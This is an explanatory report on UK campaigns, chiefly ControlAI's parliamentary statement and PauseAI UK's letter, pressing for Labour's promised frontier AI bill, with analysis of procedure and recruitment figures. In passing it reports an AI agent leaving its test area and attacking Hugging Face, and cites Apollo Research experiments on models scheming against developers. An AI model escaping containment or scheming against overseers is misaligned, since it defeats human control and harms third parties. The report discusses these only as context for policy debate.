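# Campaigns for the UK's promised frontier AI bill

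## The promise and the ways to press a government to keep it

In its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, the UK's Labour Party promised a frontier AI bill, which would place binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Labour won, but by early December 2026, after almost two and a half years in government under two prime ministers, it had not introduced the bill. Several campaigns pressed for the bill in that time or used the promise to argue for something larger. ControlAI, a campaign group, collected parliamentarians' signatures for a statement and later drafted a bill to ban superintelligence. PauseAI UK, a protest group, wrote to Google DeepMind about its safety commitments. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, and several rights groups wanted a wider law covering AI across the economy.

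### The wording of the promise

Labour made the commitment in *Kickstart economic growth*, the economic chapter of its manifesto, close to promises to support the AI sector and remove planning barriers to data centres. To make AI models safe, the party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful ones and, in the same sentence, a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. "Binding" means legal duties enforceable by penalties, unlike the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made until then. Because the promise covered only a "handful" of companies, most businesses that build or use AI would fall outside it. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the EU's AI Act has a far broader scope. Labour did not specify the duties, the regulator or the date.

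Two weeks after the election, the commitment was already weaker. Ministers use the King's Speech, which they write and the monarch reads out to open a session of Parliament, to announce their bills. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for imposing requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Unlike a promise to introduce regulation, this wording lets a government introduce nothing and still say that it is looking, or that it has found nothing appropriate. The sentence just before it says the government "will legislate" on employment rights and names the Employment Rights Bill in brackets, but the line on AI names no bill.

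Reuters, in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024), reported that the government had announced more than 35 bills but stopped short of proposing a specific law on AI. Bird & Bird found nothing about the law's content in the speech or the background notes. The best clue to its content came before the election, in February 2024, when Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary that July, said Labour would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test results. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, called the wording of the 2024 speech "somewhat more tentative" than that of the manifesto.

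Ministers sometimes went further than the weaker version. On 30 July 2024 Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a technology minister, told the House of Lords that "we will establish legislation", according to Hansard (2024), the official record of Parliament. She attributed this commitment to the King's Speech, though the speech had used only the word "seek". Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister, used almost the same words in the Lords in October, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and added that the government would consult on its proposals "in due course". Campaigners could therefore hold ministers to what they had said in Parliament as well as to the manifesto.

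### The delay

The government never held that consultation. In April 2025, Lord Vallance told the Lords that it would open later that year (Hansard, 2025). He repeated the date in a written answer in July, but by then the government was only "looking at the case for legislation" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In November, Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) relayed suggestions from Labour sources that a bill might wait for the next King's Speech. That speech, delivered on 13 May 2026, did not mention AI (UK government, *The King's Speech 2026*, 2026), and UK Parliament's *Government's Legislative Programme 2026* (2026) listed no AI bill. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July and purged Starmer's allies, according to Lawless's *UK's new prime minister gathers his Cabinet after sweeping away Starmer supporters* (2026). Kanishka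 Narayan, until then a junior minister, became Minister for Artificial Intelligence with a seat at Cabinet meetings, according to the UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026). His promotion raised the standing of the subject, but no bill followed. In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) quoted him as saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". By early December, the government's position was that international agreement should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

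Although there is no frontier bill, ministers have not refused all legislation on AI. In October 2026 they proposed a new clause to their own Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that it would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Whether such a clause partly keeps the promise is disputed, because it would give ministers a power they could choose not to use rather than place a duty on companies.

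### Frontier AI, superintelligence and extinction risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguished such models from conventional tools by the range of purposes they can serve. A model at the frontier in 2024 was well behind it by 2026, so any law needs a definition that can keep up with such changes.

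Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities across most tasks. Breese described it as hypothetical AI that campaigners believe could escape human control. ControlAI's draft bill uses a different test, based on a system's power to overcome the state. Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans. The usual argument is that people may build a system more capable than themselves, fail to give it the aims they intended, and then be unable to stop it. Some who make this argument think the danger is close. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in 2026, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

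A person can support the promised frontier bill without accepting any of this. The manifesto did not mention superintelligence or extinction, and a duty to test models before release would also be relevant to cyberattacks or help with making weapons. Breese contrasted the worry about future catastrophe with harms that AI had already done, including damage to users' mental health and a false intelligence report that could have led to fighting. People who prioritise present harms tend to want a law that covers ordinary uses of AI, such as in hiring or public services, and the frontier bill would not cover most of those.

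The campaigns that do argue from extinction risk rest on a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and put the risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, and the heads of three leading companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Politicians who raised the subject, and who until then could expect to hear that it was science fiction, could now answer that the people building the technology had signed the statement.

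The statement was short enough for people who disagreed about remedies to sign it together, which limits what anyone can infer from it. The signatories gave no probability or date and did not call for a law. A campaigner who uses the statement to support a British bill must also argue that binding rules would lower the risk, and that British rules would affect companies based mostly in the United States. Ministers have attacked the second argument. In a BBC interview in December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He pointed out that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and warned that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it regulated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

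### What Parliament can make a minister do

A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of its timetable. Backbenchers (members who are not ministers or opposition spokespeople) cannot order a minister to introduce a bill, but they have several procedures that can secure something less.

An oral question obliges a minister to come to the chamber and answer on the record, but not to say anything new. In November 2025 a peer asked about AI legislation, and the minister replied, in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025), that "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill". Other members may follow up, but each gets one answer, and the discussion moves to other subjects. When peers asked again on 16 July 2026, the ten speakers in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) went from AI regulation to public sector savings, the school curriculum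 and autonomous weapons. On legislation, the minister said that "we will legislate where we need to". Written questions work in the same way, except that the department has time to draft its reply. In January 2026 an MP asked for the timetable of an AI bill. Narayan answered a week later, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government does not speculate about legislation in future sessions, which the minister in the Lords had also said two months earlier.

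Parliamentary questions are more useful when they follow up earlier answers. Lord Vallance's written answer of July 2025 responded to a question that quoted his statement of 29 April, with its Hansard column, and asked on what date the consultation would begin. He gave no date, but the two answers together show that the government had moved from a commitment to bring forward legislation to examining the case for it. Without the second question, nobody outside government would have had that change in writing.

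A short debate lasts about an hour. Members can build an argument, and a minister has to listen and respond at the end. There is no vote on policy, so the minister risks only embarrassment.

An amendment to a government bill is the strongest of these instruments because, if both Houses accept it, it changes the law even if the minister opposes it. The amendment must fall within the scope of a bill that ministers have chosen to introduce, and it needs enough votes. The government has no majority in the Lords and often loses there, but its majority in the Commons can then remove what the peers added. The bill goes back and forth until one House gives way, usually the Lords.

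The Data (Use and Access) Bill of 2025 shows that defeated amendments can still help to shift a government's position. Ministers had not meant the bill to reform copyright, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explained, but they were consulting on copyright and AI at the same time, and the two Houses split over the issue. Peers repeatedly proposed amendments, including one that, according to Centre Think Tank, would have made AI developers disclose their use of copyrighted material. Ministers in the Commons rejected these changes, but during the bill's passage they promised talks, and two secretaries of state were due to meet peers for the first of these in November 2025. By July 2026 a minister was telling the Lords that the government's earlier copyright proposals had not commanded support from the creative industry, the technology industry or the peers themselves. The amendments were one of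 several pressures on the government, whose consultation had drawn more than 11,500 responses.

MPs and peers who are not ministers can introduce private members' bills by several routes, which the Institute for Government, a think tank, sets out. At the start of a session, 20 MPs win a place in a ballot, and their bills get priority for debate. Any other MP may present a bill without debate, or ask for leave to introduce one under the Ten Minute Rule. Peers have their own ballot, but their bills rarely become law because other private members' bills usually take precedence in the Commons. Time is the main obstacle. The Hansard Society, a research charity, points out that private members' bills have no timetable of the kind governments impose on their own bills, so a few opponents can keep talking until the day runs out. PoliticsHome put the usual success rate between 1997 and 2015 at 3%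 to 6% in a session. All seven that became law in the 2019–21 session had started in the ballot. Government support matters more than the quality of the text, and departments draft some of these bills themselves.

The Ten Minute Rule offers even less prospect of a law. An MP speaks for up to ten minutes, one opponent may reply, and the House then decides whether the bill can be introduced, according to UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Bills*. No minister has to speak. If nobody objects, the bill gets its first reading without a recorded vote, so success at this stage is poor evidence of support. The MP need not have written the bill by then, because it only has to be in print if it reaches its second reading. According to the Hansard Society's *Guide to Private Members' Bills* (2022), few of these bills become law, but the procedure is useful for generating debate and testing the opinion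 of the House.

Select committees work more slowly. These cross-party groups take evidence, question ministers in person and publish recommendations. By convention the government replies within about two months. It has to address the recommendations in writing, which an oral question cannot require, but it may reject them all. Committees add authority, particularly when their members come from the governing party. Seven of the eleven MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026 were Labour. The prime minister also answers to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of committee chairs. Burnham used a session there on 30 November 2026 to call for nations to agree that humans must always control AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

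### Why letters and pledges have only political force

A public letter has no standing in any of these procedures. The minister who receives it need not answer, and an MP who signs it can still vote the other way if the party whips require it. Its force depends on who signed it and what they might do next. Forty Labour MPs would worry a Labour whip more than forty opposition peers, since MPs can vote down the government's business in the Commons and have constituents who may ask about their signature. Campaign totals can mislead because they often include members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who cannot vote at Westminster.

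Companies' safety pledges are no easier to enforce. A developer that promises to let outsiders test its models breaks no law if it then refuses. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, had examined more than 30 of them by November 2025, but it cannot compel companies to engage with it, as a peer reminded the minister in July 2026. A campaigner who catches a company breaking a pledge can therefore publicise the breach and ask for a law that would penalise future ones.

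By convention, the Lords do not vote down a bill that carries out a manifesto commitment, which would help the frontier AI bill once it was introduced. No comparable rule makes a government introduce a bill it promised, and no court will order it to. Voters can punish a government for breaking the promise, but the next general election need not take place until August 2029.

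## ControlAI's statement and its signatories

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. From late 2024 its staff met members of the UK's legislatures and asked each to sign a short statement that ends by calling for the law Labour had promised. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed, a large number given that most of them knew little about the subject. Signing does not commit them to ControlAI's main aim of prohibiting superintelligence, and about a quarter of them do not sit at Westminster.

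### The three parts of the statement

In the first of the three paragraphs of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI researchers and the chief executives of major AI firms have urged the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority. This refers to the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023. Because the paragraph describes what other people said, a parliamentarian who thinks extinction very unlikely can sign it honestly.

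*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez's account of her work as a ControlAI policy advisor up to May 2025, explains why ControlAI relied on other people's words. If she said that AI poses an extinction risk, the listener would ask how, and she would have to prove it without any standing as an expert. If she said who had signed the 2023 sentence and handed over the list, the listener would read the names and want to know what worried these people.

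Citing the signatories of the 2023 sentence can mislead readers about who supports ControlAI's campaign. *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025) at first reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the campaign. The Epoch Times corrected the article because ControlAI had named the two scientists only as signatories of the 2023 sentence.

The middle paragraph contrasts two kinds of AI. Specialised systems, such as those advancing science and medicine, "boost growth, innovation, and public services", whereas "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security". The signatories make the claim about superintelligence themselves, without a "could" or a "might". The contrast lets an MP sign without appearing hostile to AI in hospitals or laboratories. It leaves out the general-purpose models that most people use, which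 are neither specialised nor superintelligent, even though the promised frontier bill would regulate them.

The statement does not define superintelligence. ControlAI describes it on its homepage, *Superintelligent AI*, as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive, told Friedman that it is AI able to compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and upend international stability. Under Miotti's definition, the claim about security is close to a tautology. The signatories take no position on the open questions of whether anyone can build such a system and how soon.

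In the last paragraph, the signatories declare that the UK can secure the benefits of AI and reduce its risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The wording closely follows Labour's manifesto, but ControlAI wrote of regulating systems rather than a handful of companies. It also attributed the promise to the UK instead of Labour, which makes the text easier to sign for a Conservative or a Scottish nationalist who never stood on Labour's manifesto. A Labour MP who signs is asking the government to do what their own party promised voters.

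Like the manifesto, the statement names no duties, regulator or deadline. It warns about superintelligence but asks for rules on the most powerful systems in general, without explaining how those rules would prevent the danger. Some signatories may want safety tests and others a ban. This vagueness probably made it easier to recruit signatories, but it also makes their number harder to interpret.

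### What a signature commits a parliamentarian to

Signatories agree that experts gave the warning, that superintelligence would damage security and that the UK should pass the promised law. Signing does not commit them to a probability or date for extinction, to ControlAI's draft bill or to voting for anything.

The statement does not mention a ban. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, a second account that runs to February 2026, García Martínez treats the signature as an early stage. She writes that as parliamentarians came to understand the issue, ControlAI's staff could turn to the case for a prohibition. In *Sign our open statement*, ControlAI's blunter text for the public, signatories call on their government to "immediately introduce binding rules to prevent the development of dangerous AI models". More than 200,000 people have signed it.

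ControlAI sometimes slightly overstates what the parliamentarians signed. Its homepage describes them as supporters of a campaign "on preventing extinction risk from AI", but the statement mentions extinction only as something others have warned of. Miotti describes them as lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security, which is closer to the text.

Some signatories went further than the statement. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, argued for a prohibition in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. He reasoned that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban (Browne, 2026). In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking Andy Burnham to back a bill banning superintelligence, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence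 ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). By then at least 93 MPs and peers had signed the statement. The two groups only partly overlap. John McDonnell and Lord Goldsmith signed both texts, while Baroness Benjamin, who signed the letter, was not on the statement's list in May. Counting all the statement's signatories as supporters of a ban would therefore overstate the number of supporters.

### From a cold email to a signature

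ControlAI started without contacts in Parliament. García Martínez says that she gave her first briefings in September 2024 and that systematic work started in November. But a later comparison of the campaign with others, published on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author from the group Torchbearer Community, counts from December. It describes ControlAI's method as a five-step funnel: cold outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action.

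ControlAI's staff first contacted parliamentarians who had already shown an interest in AI. This was slow, so they began writing to others without an introduction, and more replied than García Martínez had expected. She repeatedly followed up with those who did not answer, because she thought silence usually meant a full inbox. By her account, nobody was angry and some thanked her.

Briefings lasted about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attended. Beforehand they read in Hansard what the parliamentarian had said about AI. García Martínez estimated that 80% to 85% of the people she met were only somewhat familiar with AI and used it mainly for small tasks such as help with a speech. MPs typically had three to five staff, most of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers had none. Several parliamentarians told her that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits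 of AI and that they were glad to hear from someone about the risks.

After showing the list of names from 2023, she explained why the signatories were worried. Engineers do not write an AI model's abilities line by line, and even its developers understand little of how it works inside. She cited experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI models, on whether models will scheme against their developers. She compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that these products are safe before the public uses them. She quoted Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, who told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". To show that voters cared, she brought newspaper articles and a YouGov poll made with ControlAI, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

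One parliamentarian objected that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk, because "that is what boards are for". Others suspected that company heads talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful and attract investors. García Martínez answered that Bengio and Hinton had given the same warning, that Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and that some employees had been willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This deals with the suspicion about motives but does not establish that the warning is correct, which is a weakness of any argument that starts from who believes its conclusion.

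When ControlAI first showed its draft statement to MPs and their staff, they all said that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and by May 2025 about one in three of the people it had met had signed. A year later the rate was roughly 48.5%, according to lgonza, who counted only politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting.

Signatures became easier to get as the list grew. García Martínez says the first supporters were the hardest to find because no colleagues had signed before them. From about 10 names to 40 or 50, the list grew with the number of briefings. After that, supporters introduced colleagues, and meetings became easier to arrange. Part of the rise in the signing rate may therefore reflect who had already signed rather than better arguments.

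ControlAI then encouraged supporters to speak publicly. One MP had interrupted a briefing to ask what an individual member could do, since it was possible to go home "very aware" and still not know. After that, García Martínez mentioned practical steps earlier in briefings. lgonza counted 20 public statements on extinction risk from superintelligence that resulted from the briefings. Parliamentary action followed in early 2026, with two Lords debates and an amendment on emergency shutdown.

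### Staff, money and email tools

ControlAI employed between 9 and 15 people full time during 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom worked on advocacy to UK parliamentarians. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea Miotti, 2026) describes the organisation's budget as small compared to the scale of the problem but doesn't give a sum. The backer the press names most often is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

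The organisation also provides online tools for writing to elected representatives. Miotti reports that more than 30,000 people in the United States and the UK used them to send over 160,000 messages by January 2026. The British share seems to have been small. According to lgonza, ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in the UK, and the British subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails. On its homepage, where it invites visitors to send more, ControlAI attributes its parliamentary support partly to "thousands of messages from people like you". The claim is accurate, but the comparison credits the British emails with only five to ten signatures, at most 8% of the total.

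The meetings do not explain all 125 signatures either. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by May 2026, including one with the prime minister's office. If all 160 had been first briefings of unconvinced politicians, a rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 signatures. Some were follow-ups or meetings with staff only, so the true number is probably lower. At least a third of the 125 signatories must have signed some other way, for instance by email or before their meeting had properly begun. Introductions by colleagues are a plausible source and would fit García Martínez's account of how support spread.

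### Who had signed by the summer of 2026

Of the 125 signatories on 5 May 2026, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. In mid-May, ControlAI's public list had 120 people: 44 MPs, 44 peers, 16 members of the Scottish Parliament, 9 of the Welsh Senedd and 7 of the Northern Ireland Assembly.

The list does not give the MPs' parties. Of the 44, 25 had won their seats for Labour, 5 for the Scottish National Party, 4 for the Greens, 4 for Plaid Cymru and 3 for the Conservatives. The other three were a Liberal Democrat and one member each of two Northern Irish parties, Alliance and the SDLP. Support was broad but uneven, with every Green and Plaid Cymru MP elected in 2024 on the list, but only one of the 72 Liberal Democrats and nobody from Reform UK. The 25 Labour MPs are enough to draw the attention of the party's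 whips, but far too few to threaten the majority Labour won in 2024.

The peers who signed included Viscount Camrose, AI minister under Rishi Sunak; Baroness Evans of Bowes Park, a former leader of the House of Lords; and Lord Butler of Brockwell, a former head of the civil service. Some signatories may since have lost their seats. Several, including Camrose, had sat in the Lords as hereditary peers. The right to do so ended with the 2024–26 session, according to the House of Lords Library, although some hereditary peers returned as life peers. Scotland and Wales also elected new legislatures on 7 May, two days after the count.

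In August 2026 ControlAI's homepage gave the total only as "over 125", the same figure that the press had reported in July. Recruitment seems to have slowed. ControlAI passed 100 names in December 2025, about a year after it began systematic briefings, and then took five months to add the next 25, a rate of about 60 a year. García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", which may be true of mentions in Parliament but not of signatures. Recruitment may have slowed because staff turned from collecting names to promoting legislation.

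### How the recruitment compares with other campaigns

The Torchbearer comparison ranks ControlAI's outreach among the fastest and most efficient campaigns in recent British politics, and recommends that donors give ControlAI more money. It declares a conflict of interest. Torchbearer Community collaborates with ControlAI, some ControlAI staff founded the group and belong to it, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on the draft. The figures for ControlAI come from ControlAI itself. The comparison includes its working so that others can criticise it, and a recalculation does not support some of the claims.

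Of the eight campaigns they chose, the two most useful for judging speed are Zero Hour, which has asked parliamentarians to support a Climate and Nature Bill since 2020, and the People's Pledge, which asked MPs in 2011 to support a referendum on membership of the European Union. According to lgonza, ControlAI gained the support of about 94 parliamentarians a year, compared with 45 for Zero Hour and 87 for the People's Pledge. But ControlAI's figure includes members of devolved legislatures, while Zero Hour's covers only MPs and peers, and the People's Pledge figure covers only MPs.

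| Campaign and who is counted | Names | Period | Names per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| ControlAI, MPs and peers | 93 | 16 months | 70 |
| ControlAI, MPs only | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour, MPs and peers | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 |
| Zero Hour, MPs only | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge, MPs only | 87 | 12 months | 87 |

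ControlAI recruited faster than Zero Hour at Westminster, but only in the Lords. The two campaigns recruited MPs at about the same rate, and the People's Pledge recruited them about two and a half times as fast as either. ControlAI's overall rate also depends on the start date. It falls from 94 a year to 75 if the campaign is counted from September 2024, when García Martínez says she began asking for signatures, which makes it 20 months long. The comparison may also favour ControlAI, because Zero Hour's average covers more than five years and a campaign may recruit its easiest supporters first.

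The claim about efficiency also depends on which staff and signatories are counted. ControlAI's 94 names a year, divided among three staff, come to about 31 each. Zero Hour had one or two people on parliamentary work, which gives between 22 and 45 each, so the data do not show which was more efficient. If only Westminster signatories are counted, ControlAI's figure drops to about 23. The calculation also leaves out the volunteers and more than 75,000 registered supporters Zero Hour could draw on.

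The comparison also puts ControlAI's reach at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, against the 6.8% of local councillors who signed a pledge by the Palestine Solidarity Campaign. But 125 signatories are 8.9% of roughly 1,400, which is about the combined membership of the Commons and the Lords, so the figure seems to include devolved members among the signatories but not in the total. Counting only Westminster members gives 93 out of 1,400, or 6.6%. Adding the 279 seats that the devolved legislatures then had to the total gives 125 out of about 1,680, or 7.4%. Either way, ControlAI's apparent lead over the Palestine campaign, which gathered its signatures in two months, mostly disappears.

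Comparing rates makes sense only if the campaigns asked for similar things, and several did not. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters. Results UK, a development charity, counted members of parliamentary groups that it helps to run. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a campaign begun in 2005 for a climate law, counted 412 MPs who had signed an early day motion, a formal proposal that the Commons rarely debates. lgonza acknowledges that joining a group or signing such a motion requires very little of an MP.

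The authors rate ControlAI's request as a high commitment and the People's Pledge's as a moderate one, which is hard to defend. A referendum is a specific demand, and 81 Conservative MPs defied their whips to vote for one in October 2011. Zero Hour asks for support for the text of a bill, whereas ControlAI's three paragraphs repeat a governing party's promise without specifying its content. However, a politician risks ridicule by signing a text that mentions human extinction, while a supporter of a climate bill does not. The authors also have a good case that the subject was new, since they found only one serving legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk before ControlAI began.

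They also argue that ControlAI lacked every structural advantage they looked for, such as founders with political connections, famous early supporters or existing public concern. But it could show parliamentarians a warning signed by the heads of the companies it wanted to regulate and a manifesto commitment by the party in power, each of which is rare at the start of a campaign.

Getting the government to act is a harder test of a campaign than collecting signatures. The Big Ask, a climate campaign, began in May 2005, and the government announced a Climate Change Bill in the Queen's Speech 18 months later. ControlAI began systematic briefings in November 2024, but the King's Speech 18 months later did not mention AI. The comparison is uneven, because The Big Ask had around 200,000 letter-writers and a coalition of more than 100 organisations. The paper concedes that signatures are not policy,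 and that some parliamentarians might have reached the same views without a briefing.

### The 100th name and the government's reply

ControlAI announced on 11 December 2025 that the number of signatories had passed 100 that week. The Guardian had already reported the story, and other outlets covered it afterwards. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) presented the campaign as a call for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, to show independence from the White House, which opposed strict rules. The statement does not mention the United States or its government.

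Individual signatories also made comments that went beyond the statement. According to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, Camrose called for binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, to ensure that developers tested them and fitted them with off switches. Lord Goldsmith said governments were far behind the companies. Miotti accused AI companies of lobbying to stall regulation by claiming that it would crush innovation, and pointed out that some of them had also warned that AI could destroy humanity.

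A spokesperson for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then led on AI policy, replied that "AI is already regulated in the UK". The spokesperson told Friedman that the department had been clear that UK law needed to be made ready for AI, and that its position had not changed. Many uses of AI are regulated, since existing regulators apply their own rules to the firms they oversee. But existing rules did not impose the duties that the signatories wanted for developers of the most powerful models. DSIT neither repeated the manifesto promise nor withdrew it. That same week Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said she was especially worried about teenagers' use of chatbots and ordered a review of gaps in the Online Safety Act, so ministers evidently did not think existing law was complete.

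That month, a Labour signatory made the case to the party's own supporters on LabourList. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* quotes the manifesto and points out that more than a year had passed without a bill. It blames "competing priorities", a kinder explanation than the lobbying Miotti blamed, and perhaps a shrewder one for that readership. The article also cites the ControlAI statement but goes well beyond it, proposing a bill that would make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with the AI Security Institute as the likely regulator.

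The author presented such a ban as a way to keep Labour's promise. The manifesto's wording alone does not support that reading, because a government could keep the promise by imposing testing duties while leaving the pursuit of superintelligence lawful. Still, the article shows how an easily quoted promise was used to support a demand that Labour had never put to voters.

### The call for formal recognition

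By July 2026 the campaign was also publicly calling for AI to be formally recognized as a security threat. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, a "Letter from London" column in Fortune, Ahmed (2026) wrote that politicians in the city increasingly thought it should be. These politicians were ControlAI's supporters, by then more than 125 lawmakers from across the UK. The column describes a campaign and does not report any decision by Parliament, the government or any London authority.

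Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP, led the call, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari endorsed the campaign. Berger told Ahmed that success would mean serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities and formal recognition of superintelligent AI as a national and global security threat, "with guardrails put in place". Such recognition follows from the statement's sentence about security, but ministers could grant it without placing any duty on developers. The statement does not mention investment in British AI, which some people who fear a race to superintelligence might not welcome.

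Berger spoke shortly after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had left its test area and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She said she could hardly believe how far she had to scroll down the news to find it. Incidents like this make it difficult to credit ControlAI alone with parliamentarians' growing interest. García Martínez herself names the speed of AI development and visible harms such as sexualised deepfakes as outside causes.

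### Objections to the money and to the focus on extinction

Tallinn's support raises questions about whose concerns ControlAI represents. He made his fortune in technology and was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, two companies that a frontier law would cover. Funding ControlAI would be an odd way to protect those investments, since the group wants to outlaw the system that such companies are trying to build. The stronger worry is that a few wealthy donors can decide which AI risks get a professional campaign in Parliament.

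*The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*, an essay from inside the campaign, gives some support to that worry. It says ControlAI began with short campaigns on the 2023 Bletchley summit, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes "to get things going funding-wise", and later raised money for sustained work on extinction risk. Its larger complaint is that people in AI safety keep finding alternatives to telling the public and policymakers plainly about that risk. On this account, ControlAI's early need for money drew it away from its real subject, and later funding let it return. That answers the charge that ControlAI took up extinction risk to please donors, but it also confirms that funding influenced what the group worked on.

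A commenter on the essay doubted that the signatures meant much, suggesting that many MPs dislike AI anyway, so getting 35 of them to sign a critical statement is neither hard nor very important. The commenter also noted that Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru signatory, had spent much of one speech on Apollo's experiments, and suggested that people who test AI models were therefore of some use even from ControlAI's point of view. The reply was that the essay was about people's avoidance of extinction risk, not ControlAI's effectiveness, which did not answer the objection. The statement praises specialised AI, so MPs who simply dislike AI would be unlikely to choose it to express that dislike. But only a vote, or a public stand taken at some risk to themselves, would show how firmly the signatories hold their views.

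Others object to the focus on future catastrophe. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that such talk helps AI companies. Tobacco firms fought regulation by spreading doubt about the evidence of harm, whereas AI firms, he writes, flood the debate with possible future risks. He heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which studies how automated systems affect society. In a position paper, the group takes long-term risks seriously but warns that outsized attention to superintelligence weakens the governance of models that already need it.

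Neither text is about ControlAI, and the first argument fits it poorly, because a company that wants to avoid regulation gains little from a campaign for binding rules. AlgorithmWatch's objection is a bigger problem for ControlAI. The signatories call for regulation of the most powerful systems, which would include models already in use. A ban on superintelligence would not cover those models, so the objection became stronger as ControlAI shifted from campaigning for the promised law towards campaigning for a prohibition.

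Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the UK, and found that reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured individual worry, so they do not show how MPs divide their limited time between superintelligence and the harms that constituents already report. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the experiments and credits ControlAI with persuading parliamentarians, but argues that extinction is the wrong theme for a mass campaign, because people are more likely to organise and write letters about things closer to their own lives. The recruitment figures fit that argument. Private briefings about extinction won over nearly half of the unconvinced politicians who attended, while more than 10,000 emails from the public produced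 at most ten signatures.

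## PauseAI UK's letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge

In August 2025, 60 parliamentarians signed a public letter, organised by PauseAI UK, accusing Google DeepMind of releasing a powerful model without the safety information that Google had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, replied that it was keeping its promises. The UK had not passed a frontier AI bill, so Parliament and the public depended largely on such promises to learn how companies tested their models.

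### What the companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, six weeks before Labour won the general election, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Google, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments in the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, but added that a voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

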